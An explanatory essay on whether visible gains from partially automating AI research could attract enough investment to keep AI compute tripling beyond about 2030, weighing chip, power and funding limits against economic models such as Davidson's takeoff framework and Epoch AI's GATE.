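# Partial automation of AI research as a driver of AI investment

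## Why AI compute growth is expected to slow around 2030

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. It has recently grown about threefold a year, but many forecasters expect growth to slow sometime between 2028 and 2032, when money, advanced chips or electricity run short. A compute slowdown, or saturation point, is the point at which AI compute starts growing more slowly than it has recently.

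AI laboratories have begun to partially automate their research, meaning that AI does some of the coding and research while people do or direct the rest. For example, a model writes the code and runs the experiment, and a researcher decides what is worth testing. Some analysts argue that visible gains from this would attract enough investment to keep compute growing at its present pace for longer. Whether this is plausible depends on what would cause the slowdown and how much it would take to delay it.

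Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal values that turn an input into an output, until its answers improve. More compute allows more parameters and more data. Running the trained model, called inference, takes compute for every answer, and takes more when the model reasons at length first. Researchers also run experiments to look for better methods. Successful experiments raise algorithmic efficiency, so a given level of capability needs less compute. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, updated October 2026), Benjamin Todd puts this reduction at tenfold every two years.

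The research group Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public count of AI chips, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world's stock tripled that year. OpenAI's compute grew faster, about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. The largest training runs have grown faster still. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts their growth at four to five times a year since 2010. Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips as long as developers keep devoting a larger share of chips to them. Forecasts of a slowdown differ in which of these quantities they cover, which explains some of their apparent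 disagreement.

Partial automation covers a wide range. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, separates coding, which helps a laboratory run experiments faster, from "research taste", the ability to set directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. In this model, an AI that could replace a laboratory's whole coding staff would still leave people choosing what to study. Progress is usually measured by uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a coder's or researcher's output in a given time. Uplift in coding overstates uplift in research. 80,000 Hours notes that if coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output only roughly doubles.

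### The growth identity

The new compute that the world buys in a year depends on how much it spends and on how much processing a dollar buys. In growth rates:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in chip performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips provide about 30 per cent more compute for the same money each year. To triple compute in a year, buyers must therefore multiply their spending by 3 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.3. Four such years multiply spending by about 28.

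Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power plants (capital expenditure, or capex), according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. Twenty-eight times that sum would be about $20 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of the world's current annual output. This figure is only illustrative, because some of the $725 billion goes on things other than AI and other companies buy AI chips too.

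The spending estimate is also sensitive to how fast chips are assumed to improve. 80,000 Hours attributes threefold annual growth in compute to a doubling of spending and a 1.6-fold gain from chips, which includes how much better newer chips suit AI work. If the yearly gain from chips is 1.6-fold rather than 1.3-fold, spending has to grow about 1.9-fold a year, or twelvefold over four years, which would bring the four firms' spending to about $9 trillion. That is much less than the 1.3-fold gain implies, but still far more than the operating profits that now fund most of the construction.

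The identity describes purchases of compute, and growth in the installed stock slows more gradually than growth in purchases. Suppose the stock has been tripling every year and spending then goes flat. If each year's chips provide 1.3 times as much compute per dollar as the previous year's, and older chips stay in use, the stock still grows about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. Annual growth then falls gradually towards 1.3-fold. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a progress "wall" in 2029 even if spending levels off.

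The stock of compute tripled in 2025, which is more than the formula gives. The largest cloud companies have been raising capex by about 70 per cent a year, and multiplying 1.7 by the formula's other factor, 1.3, gives growth of about 2.2 times a year. Part of the difference presumably came from AI's growing share of those budgets and from buyers outside the group. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it cannot keep adding to growth indefinitely.

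### Money, chips and power

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues from funding limits alone that compute growth will slow. It compares the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one under construction for the company in Abilene, Texas, for 2026. The newer cluster has about 160 times the raw processing power, equivalent to growth of 3.55 times a year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4 a year, and the cost of the largest system rises about 2.35 times a year. At that rate, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the author thought just about possible, and $770 billion in 2030, which the author did not think possible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stops rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would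 take another 22 years.

The funding limit has loosened since the post was published, but it remains. Four companies now plan to spend in one year about five times what the post allowed for a single system in 2028, and Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. 80,000 Hours puts the leading AI developers' annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at around $100 billion. These sums still don't pay for $770 billion systems, but they suggest that the funding limit rises as AI companies succeed commercially. Later forecasts put more weight on factories as a constraint.

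A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* calculated growth in AI compute another way, by multiplying growth in processing per square millimetre of chip, growth in the total area of chip produced, and growth in the share of that area going to AI. The commenter estimated these annual factors at 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 for the next three years, which multiply to a little over 3.3. Once AI has taken all the spare capacity, its share stops growing, and chip output can rise only as fast as manufacturers build new plants. For that period, the commenter guessed annual factors of 1.2 for processing per square millimetre and 1.3 for chip area, so compute would grow about 1.56 times a year.

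Todd's forecast in 80,000 Hours follows the same logic with newer data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. AI chips now take up around half. Once that share doubles again, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build plants, which depends on the supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Even at full capacity, Todd writes, ASML might supply only enough to raise world chip output by 20 per cent a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, compute would grow by about 50 per cent a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five. He attributes the 20 per cent figure to remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel and a forecast by the AI Futures Project, so it has less independent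 support than its frequent repetition might suggest.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws on the same two sources and reaches a similar curve. It measures AI compute by the electrical power of data centres, with growth slowing from 3.4 times a year historically to about 2.2 times today and 1.25 times by 2031. Capacity rises from roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031. The forecast assumes about 700 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines worldwide by 2031. In theory, those machines could produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards, but other products need some of them, and memory and packaging also impose limits. Half of the theoretical output would give 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above the forecast.

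Compute grows faster than power capacity because each generation of chips does more with a given amount of power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its compute quadrupled. At that rough ratio, today's 2.2-fold growth in power means about 2.9-fold growth in compute, the familiar rate, and 1.25-fold growth in power in 2031 would mean about 1.7-fold growth in compute. The forecasts of slower compute growth are therefore closer together than they look, at roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times a year.

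Electricity is the other physical limit in Todd's account. If AI chip sales continue at current levels, the chips will use 4 per cent or more of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40 per cent or more. He thinks a build-out on that scale is possible, but regulation or a shortage of skilled labour could block it. Large projects also have long lead times between the decision to build capacity and its first use, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* treats as a separate constraint on growth.

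The AI Futures Project expects compute growth to slow gradually. In April 2025, the group's *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 projected that world compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, and the leading company's by 3.4, until the end of 2027. By December the group had lowered its forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy. Slower growth in compute and staff together delayed its forecast date for superhuman coding by about a year.

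Unlike some other forecasts, *AI in 2030* concluded that compute could stay on its exponential trend until 2030 if investment kept growing. But it projected that installed chip capacity would grow only 2.3 times a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs would grow four- to fivefold. At the time, those runs occupied about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity while they ran. A leading laboratory can keep its own compute growing quickly after the world total has slowed by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

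Epoch AI has since estimated how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Together they probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its stock, they would hold about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it, capex would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

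The 2030 date is also uncertain. Soon after the large models of 2020, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the cost of training and the limited supply of chips would end the growth of compute, and that the slowdown "may have already begun". Compute has since grown many times over. The limits CSET named were real, but investors were willing to spend far more than had seemed reasonable to assume.

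### What a slowdown would do to AI capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

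Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, which is raw compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency in turn improves with the compute that goes into experiments, though each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles within months into growing at a fixed multiple of that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a laboratory's research compute. The result is:

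growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage change in the time horizon when training compute rises by one per cent and algorithms stay the same. This elasticity is estimated at about 0.45. The term r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes with each point of growth in experimental compute. Both the time horizon and compute have grown at steady rates since 2019, which suggests that ε is constant and that the two growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the time horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so half of threefold growth is about 1.7-fold. A fall from threefold growth to the 1.5-fold growth in the chip forecasts would be steeper, and would lengthen a seven-month doubling time for the horizon to about nineteen months.

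The paper tests whether ε is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between horizon and compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within families, or 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently developers had trained each model. The paper does not treat this small test as decisive.

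The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported by *The Information* in September 2025, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. It projects that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than if the past trend had continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the period of slower growth.

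Two checks tested how robust this result is. With human researchers added as an input to algorithmic progress, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent, close to the original 50. With declining returns to compute, which the flattening in the data hints at, the delays grew, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon. The model's calendar dates are now outdated. 80,000 Hours reports that the horizon has doubled every four months since 2024 and that by September 2026 leading models had passed 16 hours at 50 per cent reliability. In the model, faster early growth also shortens the delays, because more milestones are reached before the slowdown. The proportional relation between compute growth and horizon growth is still useful, and it makes the timing of the slowdown very important.

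Whitfill and colleagues take the path of compute as given and assume away any acceleration from AI labour. Partial automation could undermine both assumptions through two loops. In the research loop, AI that does research may improve algorithms, which makes AI more capable even with the same compute. In the investment loop, more capable AI may lead to more spending on compute, which makes AI more capable again. That spending can be driven by revenue customers already pay (the revenue channel) or by expected returns before the revenue exists (the expectations channel).

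By the growth identity, each further year of threefold compute growth needs about 2.3 times the previous year's spending. It also needs the chip plants and power stations to turn that money into working machines. 80,000 Hours says that trillions of dollars in AI revenue might overcome even the limits at ASML and in electricity supply. Partial automation of coding and research, with people still directing the work, could delay the slowdown if its early gains raise spending and supply by that much soon enough.

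## The argument that early automation gains will keep investment growing

The argument for a later slowdown is a chain of four links:

1. AI visibly speeds up coding and research at the leading laboratories, while people still direct the work.
2. The faster work raises the laboratories' revenue now, or the returns that investors expect later.
3. Investors and technology companies respond by putting more money into AI.
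4. The money becomes working chips, data centres and power supply before compute growth would have slowed, or soon enough afterwards to revive it.

The argument requires that the gains be large, that they be public, and that the people who control capital respond by continuing to multiply their spending by roughly 2.3 each year, the rate that threefold compute growth requires. AI does not have to replace researchers for this to happen. If any of the three conditions fails, automation does not delay the slowdown. Writers who have made the argument each defend some of these conditions and assume others.

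### Why coding matters twice

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin gives three reasons why AI companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill. A computer can check automatically whether a program works, which provides a clear signal for training. Programmers earn high salaries, so tools that do part of their job have a large market. Better coding models also speed up the companies' own research.

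Customers pay for the coding tool, and the laboratory spends the income on compute or uses it to persuade lenders. Anthropic also earns more from each answer than the answer costs to produce, which leaves it money for research and training. Wiblin thinks growing revenue will keep investors funding new chips, but he is much less sure that automated coding will greatly speed up research.

Using the model as a research tool increases investment by raising investors' expectations. The staff use it to run more experiments, and the laboratory's next model arrives sooner or is better than expected. Investors conclude that larger gains are close and offer more money.

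### The race between revenue and the cost of compute

Todd, in 80,000 Hours, describes the period from 2028 to 2032 as a race for AI models to earn enough to pay for their next round of training before it becomes unaffordable. He also describes a separate race for AI to start contributing to algorithmic research before the supply of human researchers runs out.

On Todd's figures, the developers can already afford the next round of scaling. He expects a leading training run in about 2028 to cost around $10 billion, a tenth of the frontier companies' present annualised revenue. Increasing compute another hundredfold would cost trillions of dollars. He thinks companies could afford this too if AI revenue reached trillions, which on current trends would take one to three years.

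Todd extrapolates from frontier AI revenue, which has more than tripled every year for over four years. If it keeps tripling from $100 billion in late 2026, it would reach $8.1 trillion in four years and pass $10 trillion about ten weeks later, which fits his date of around 2030. Growth has also been speeding up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. Todd writes that at the latest rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion in two and a half years, though the exact figure is 2.7 years, or the middle of 2029.

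Whether such revenue could sustain compute growth depends on how fast spending has to rise. The table compares this revenue with the spending needed to keep compute purchases tripling, starting from the $725 billion that the four big technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

| | Late 2026 | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI revenue, growing threefold a year | $0.1 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $8.1 trillion |
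| Spending needed if chips improve 1.3-fold a year | $0.7 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $21 trillion |
| Spending needed if chips improve 1.6-fold a year | $0.7 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $9 trillion |

If revenue triples each year, in 2030 it would cover about 40 per cent of the spending with slower chip improvement and about 90 per cent with faster improvement, up from about 14 per cent today. The comparison is rough because not all of the spending is for AI, AI also earns money outside the frontier laboratories, and revenue has to cover salaries and other costs as well. Still, it is fairly clear that revenue would grow faster than spending but remain below it in 2030. If revenue kept growing 5.5-fold a year, it would overtake spending in about two years at either rate of chip improvement.

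Until revenue catches up, someone has to cover the difference from other profits, borrowing or new shares. The difference is about $0.6 trillion now. In 2030 it would be about $1 trillion if chips improve quickly, or $12 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's current output, if they improve slowly. So at threefold revenue growth, revenue alone can't fund the continued growth in investment. Investors would have to provide a lot of money in the expectation of later returns.

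*The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*, an article from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, reports an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The five largest cloud companies are on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined cash flow from operations. The analysis finds that the AI infrastructure built from 2025 to 2032 would need about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to return 10 per cent before financing costs. To reach that level from $100 billion, revenue would have to almost double every year. If it tripled every year, it would pass that level in early 2030.

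Revenue on its present trend could justify a build-out the size of the one in the Brookings analysis with years to spare, but that build-out is modest. It adds about 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, little more than half of what Europe 2031 forecasts the world will add by 2031, and growth is already slowing in that forecast. Keeping compute tripling every year would cost much more.

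Todd's extrapolation also depends on the additional compute that AI revenue is supposed to pay for. He chose $10 trillion as an order-of-magnitude guess at what AI would earn if it could do most remote work. That is just under a tenth of world output, and white-collar workers receive about a quarter of world output in wages. AI is unlikely to earn that much unless it becomes far more capable, which probably requires more compute. Todd accepts that revenue growth would slow if capabilities stalled. The extrapolation therefore shows how revenue and compute could support each other's growth, but it is weaker evidence that they will.

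In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd gives a reason to expect growth in compute and growth in revenue to reinforce each other. A company that doubles its compute can run twice as many copies of its models, which should earn almost twice as much. It also has twice as much compute for training, so the models improve and each copy earns more. Todd reports that frontier companies have increased their compute three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. At the middle of both ranges, each 1 per cent increase in compute has come with an increase of about 1.2 per cent in revenue.

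If that ratio held, each round of compute would be easier to fund than the last. But revenue would have grown somewhat even with the same chips, because algorithms improved over the same years and customers learned to use the products. Todd's larger numbers are also for a later stage of automation, in which a chip that costs $2 an hour to run does the work of an office worker and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. A coding assistant that still needs supervision would earn less, and demand for it could run out sooner.

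Todd argues at length that revenue can pay for compute. He treats automated research mainly as a source of better algorithms and leaves its effect on investors' decisions largely implicit.

### Why expectations could act sooner

A laboratory has to finish a product, release it and find customers before its revenue rises, but investors can change their expectations as soon as they learn that its research is going faster. They can also do so on much weaker evidence, because they price a company on what it might earn over many years.

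A modest gain in research speed could attract investment out of proportion to its immediate commercial value, because it can raise investors' estimates of how likely further automation is. Suppose, for illustration, that an investor sees a 5 per cent chance that AI will do most AI research within a few years. A laboratory then reports results that are four times as likely if this is going to happen as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the investor should raise the probability to about 17 per cent. If nearly all of the laboratory's value depends on AI doing most AI research, the investor should now value it at more than three times as much, even though its earnings have not changed.

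Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* supports part of this reasoning. It says that companies can invest far ahead of their returns if they see enough potential, and that investment could rise above its trend if further progress made the market more confident. But its main case rests on revenue. The largest AI developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year. If that trend continued, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to match the hardware investment needed for the largest training runs. Developers would then see evidence of value at each stage before paying for the next. Epoch AI does say that substantial automation of research could push AI off its trend, but it presents this as a change in how companies develop AI, separate from what investors will fund.

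Companies also have a motive to invest in being the first to automate AI research. Todd thinks that automated research could compress three to five years of progress into less than one. A company that automated research a few months before its rivals might gain a lead that they could not close later by spending more. Even investors who think this unlikely could want a stake in a contender, and profitable technology companies could want to spend defensively. Todd suggests that xAI, Meta or Google might attempt a $10 billion training run even if AI revenue stopped growing now.

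Partial automation may also make compute more valuable to the laboratories themselves. Wiblin points out that if AI did the work of a laboratory's staff, the shortage of chips for experiments and training would become more severe. He gives this as a reason to doubt that automated research would speed up progress very much. But the shortage also supports the investment argument, because a laboratory with more good experiments than chips to run them on has a stronger reason to buy chips.

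Investors can change their minds quickly. 80,000 Hours quotes Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, as saying in January 2026 that AI's output was insightful for a few sentences and "garbage" after that. By May he was saying that AI agents did in hours or days work that had taken people with advanced finance degrees weeks or months. Griffin was talking about finance, so his example shows only how quickly a professional investor can respond to partial automation he has seen for himself.

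Opinion can reverse just as quickly. Wiblin describes the industry as gloomy about AI agents in October 2025 and enthusiastic two months later, and thinks such swings since 2021 have been somewhat independent of the underlying technology. Investors who commit capital early on weak evidence can also withdraw it early for equally weak reasons, which is awkward when a data centre or chip plant takes years to build.

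Some evidence suggests that expectations already support a large share of spending. The five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to roughly double that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter therefore use the spending to infer how large a productivity boom the companies must be preparing for. This supports the link from expectations to capital, but it doesn't show whether the companies are investing because they expect faster AI research, because they expect sales to ordinary businesses, or because each fears falling behind the others.

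### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. It can be partly tested because he included dates and dollar amounts. The chapter on the "trillion-dollar cluster" forecast that many trillions of dollars would go into chips, data centres and power as AI revenue grew rapidly, and that a single training cluster might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

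Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to double about every six months and reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) quotes his prediction that large technology companies would then "be willing to go all out", each investing at least many hundreds of billions of dollars and borrowing on a similar scale. He put worldwide investment in AI at about $500 billion for 2026.

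The spending forecast has turned out too low. The four companies' budgets for 2026 alone exceed it, although they cover more than AI. Revenue was slower to arrive, and the frontier companies needed their combined sales to reach about $100 billion in the autumn. The companies had committed to the 2026 build-out before revenue reached the level that Aschenbrenner thought would trigger this spending. Growing sales surely encouraged them, but they were also spending in anticipation of later revenue.

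Aschenbrenner's forecast gives less support to the idea that partial automation of research attracts investment. In the chapter on the trillion-dollar cluster, he argues that ordinary product revenue attracts the capital that funds construction. The essay discusses automated research in a different chapter, where hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. That research loop starts only after AI can replace human researchers.

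Fortune (2026) reports that he now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay's thesis. Some investors evidently accept his reasoning, though the fund also gives him a financial interest in others accepting it.

### Why partial automation could be enough

An investor who buys into a laboratory today is betting on what it will be able to do in several years, so a trend in research speed can be as good a reason to invest as a finished automated researcher. If AI helped a laboratory's staff run slightly more experiments last year, twice as many this year and five times as many next year, an investor could reasonably buy in well before AI could do the research on its own. Waiting until then would mean paying a much higher price, or finding that the best-placed laboratories no longer needed the money.

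In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Dean Ball describes what this intermediate stage might look like. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains in existing methods and 200 explore new ones. Current models write code well, are less reliable at running experiments over several days, and rarely produce interesting research ideas. But a good researcher could supply the ideas and have many automated junior researchers test many variations of each.

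Ball starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a laboratory's methods become about four times as efficient each year. Ball suggests that automation might raise that figure to 4.8 times, eight times or, in an extreme case he considers unlikely, 40 times. In his most pessimistic case, automated researchers only speed up the discovery of gains that people would have found anyway. Even the smaller improvements could matter to an investor who expected larger ones to follow.

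One difficulty with this argument is that outsiders may not see the gains. Ball expects the automation to happen almost entirely out of public view. AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so many might not notice if it improved faster still. The laboratories are also starting to use much larger data centres, so when a better model appears, outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the improvement came from automated research and how much from the new chips.

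Large investors can ask a laboratory for information that the public never sees. They may also be content to fund rapid progress without knowing its cause. But if so, the argument that automation will delay a slowdown is weaker, because forecasts of a slowdown around 2030 already include several more years of impressive models and rising revenue. Partial automation delays the slowdown only if it raises progress, or confidence in future progress, above the level already included in those forecasts.

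AI laboratories can make the gains visible by publishing figures on their own use of AI, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. Wiblin finds Anthropic's evidence impressive but inconclusive, since it comes mostly from coding and relies partly on staff impressions. Because the companies reporting these gains would also receive the investment, a careful investor should discount their reports.

### From capital to machines in time

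The last link depends on when the money arrives as well as how much there is. At threefold growth, frontier AI revenue reaches $1 trillion a year only in late 2028, when many forecasters expect compute growth to be slowing already. Power equipment ordered with that money would come into use even later. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits Aschenbrenner with recognising early that power could limit AI more than chips. He reports that delivery times for the largest gas turbines have reached six years and that manufacturers have sold their output through 2027. With a six-year wait, a turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive at the end of 2032.

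Todd defends this link by arguing that AI companies could pay far more for scarce inputs than they do now. Electricity makes up only a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times the usual price. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, which is small beside trillions of dollars in AI revenue. Both points suggest that money could eventually expand supply, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so quickly. Companies that want more capacity around 2030 have to order the equipment with the longest waits before the revenue exists. The argument therefore depends on the expectations channel, the only one of the two that could release enough money early enough.

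## How economic models represent the loop from AI capability to investment

Several economists and forecasters have modelled the loop from AI capability to investment. Their models differ most in what drives investment. In the oldest, spending speeds up once AI reaches a level of capability that the modeller picks. In later ones, a hypothetical planner chooses the spending, or spending rises in step with output. Some forecasting models have no investment decision, and their compute growth is set in advance.

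The argument for a later slowdown depends on investors seeing AI research speed up and revising their expectations. Only one of these models includes anything like this, and only as an optional feature.

### Spending that speeds up at a threshold

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would find the automation profitable and could arrange it within a year. His model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, which is compute adjusted for algorithm quality. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which speeds up research on algorithms and chips and raises world output.

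Higher output raises AI investment because spending on the largest training run is a share of world output. If automation lifts economic growth from 3 to 7 per cent a year, that spending also grows four percentage points faster, which is small compared with threefold growth in compute.

Most of the extra investment comes from a separate assumption that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic potential. Davidson's best guess is that this happens when AI could readily automate 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he equates this with about $3 trillion a year of economic value.

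In Davidson's model, the wake-up raises annual growth in the labour and equipment devoted to chip research from about 4 per cent to 17 per cent. Growth in human labour for AI software research rises from about 20 to 25 per cent. World spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, and the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson based these rates on how fast industries have grown when demand suddenly rose, including wartime munitions and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

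These assumptions imply slower compute growth than the term "wake-up" suggests. Spending that doubles every three years grows about 1.26-fold a year. Davidson also expects compute per dollar to double about every three years at first, so the compute the world buys would grow about 1.6-fold a year (1.26 × 1.26), which is within the range forecasters now give for growth after the slowdown. Compute for the largest training run grows much faster in the model, but only while the run can take a bigger share of the world's chips.

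Figures in a set of slides on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, support the same conclusion. Spending on the largest training runs had grown about 3.2-fold a year over the previous decade, but the slides project growth of only about twofold a year between 20 per cent automation and full automation. They mention a wake-up as a reason for faster growth, and limits on budgets and chips as a reason for slower growth. The lower projected rate suggests that the limits have the larger effect.

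Extra money for chip research takes longer still to have an effect. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research yields about five doublings of compute per dollar. But if growth in annual spending jumps from 5 to 17 per cent, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10 per cent a year. A wake-up in 2026 would therefore have most of its effect on chip performance after 2030. In a companion post, Davidson adds that new researchers may need years of training, that doubling their number less than doubles progress, and that the chip supply chain is too complex to expand quickly.

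Investment has already grown faster than Davidson's model assumed. The largest cloud companies have been raising capex by about 70 per cent a year, whereas the model has chip spending growing by 26 per cent a year after the wake-up. The frontier AI companies have revenue of about $100 billion a year, a thirtieth of his $3 trillion threshold for the wake-up. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because the threshold is the value AI could add if firms adopted it wherever it was profitable, and revenue lags behind that. Still, investors seem to have needed much less proof than he assumed, which gives some support to the expectations channel.

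Davidson lists as a limitation that the model leaves out companies' incentives to invest in training runs and research. Instead, he makes what he calls "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after the wake-up. He mentions that the money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from impressive demonstrations that attract outside capital. These correspond to the revenue and expectations channels, but he estimates only their combined effect.

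Davidson's model can show what would follow from a jump in investment at 6 per cent automation. It doesn't explain why the jump would happen at 6 per cent instead of 2 or 20, or link it to the automation of AI research in particular. In the best-guess run, automation shortens the transition from about twelve years to five, but this reduction combines the effects of faster research and higher output, so it doesn't isolate the investment loop's contribution.

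### Spending chosen by a planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, treats investment as the choice of an imaginary "social planner" who runs the world economy and divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, AI compute, and research on chips and algorithms. Compute lets AI automate tasks, automation raises output, and the planner can reinvest the extra output. The planner chooses the path that gives a representative household the most benefit from consumption over its lifetime, with later consumption counting for less.

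An invented example shows why such a planner would invest early. Suppose that full automation would add $50 trillion a year to world output, and that extra spending on compute today would bring automation forward from eleven years away to ten. The world would gain an extra year of the higher output, worth $50 trillion, about ten years from now. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, this is worth about $31 trillion today, so the planner should be willing to spend up to that amount, even if AI has not earned anything yet. A private company that expected to keep a tenth of the gain would spend at most about $3 trillion.

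GATE predicts that spending on compute may exceed 10 per cent of world output, about fifty times its level in early 2025, and that this spending comes before AI produces much value. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes 20 per cent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Tripling compute purchases every year would cost about that much in 2030 if chips improve 1.3-fold a year, so in GATE unwillingness to invest would not cause a slowdown around then. Actual AI capex is almost 1 per cent of world output, about a twentieth of what the planner would spend.

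Epoch AI calls the $20 trillion prediction unrealistic and attributes it to the model's simplifications, particularly the assumption that software alone can replace people at every task. In practice, AI would need robots or other equipment for many tasks. The assumption exaggerates the reward for automation, which leads a planner to spend more to reach it sooner. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of how AI investment might behave.

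The planner also has advantages that no investor has. It has perfect foresight in the standard version of the model, according to the technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025). The planner also counts every benefit to society, including those that would go to a company's customers and competitors. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid potentially arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. The model still includes some frictions, such as adjustment costs, which penalise expanding capital too quickly. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits would spill over to others.

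In a model with perfect foresight, the planner already knows how automation will unfold, so faster research at a laboratory does not change the planner's expectations. Partial automation can therefore raise investment only through its actual effects on technology and output.

In another optional setting, which is closer to the argument for a later slowdown, investors are unsure how much compute it takes to automate a given share of tasks and revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment compared with perfect foresight. Unexpectedly good results could then raise investment, as the argument requires, and poor results could reduce it. But these beliefs are about automation across the whole economy, so the setting still doesn't show how investors would respond to news from inside an AI laboratory.

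Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it unclear how GATE handles some of the most important questions, including how the returns to software research decline as it approaches its limits and whether AI could change how fast companies build chip plants. The second question matters a great deal for a slowdown around 2030, because if construction can't speed up, much of the planner's money would raise chip prices without producing many more chips.

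### Loops that reinforce each other across sectors

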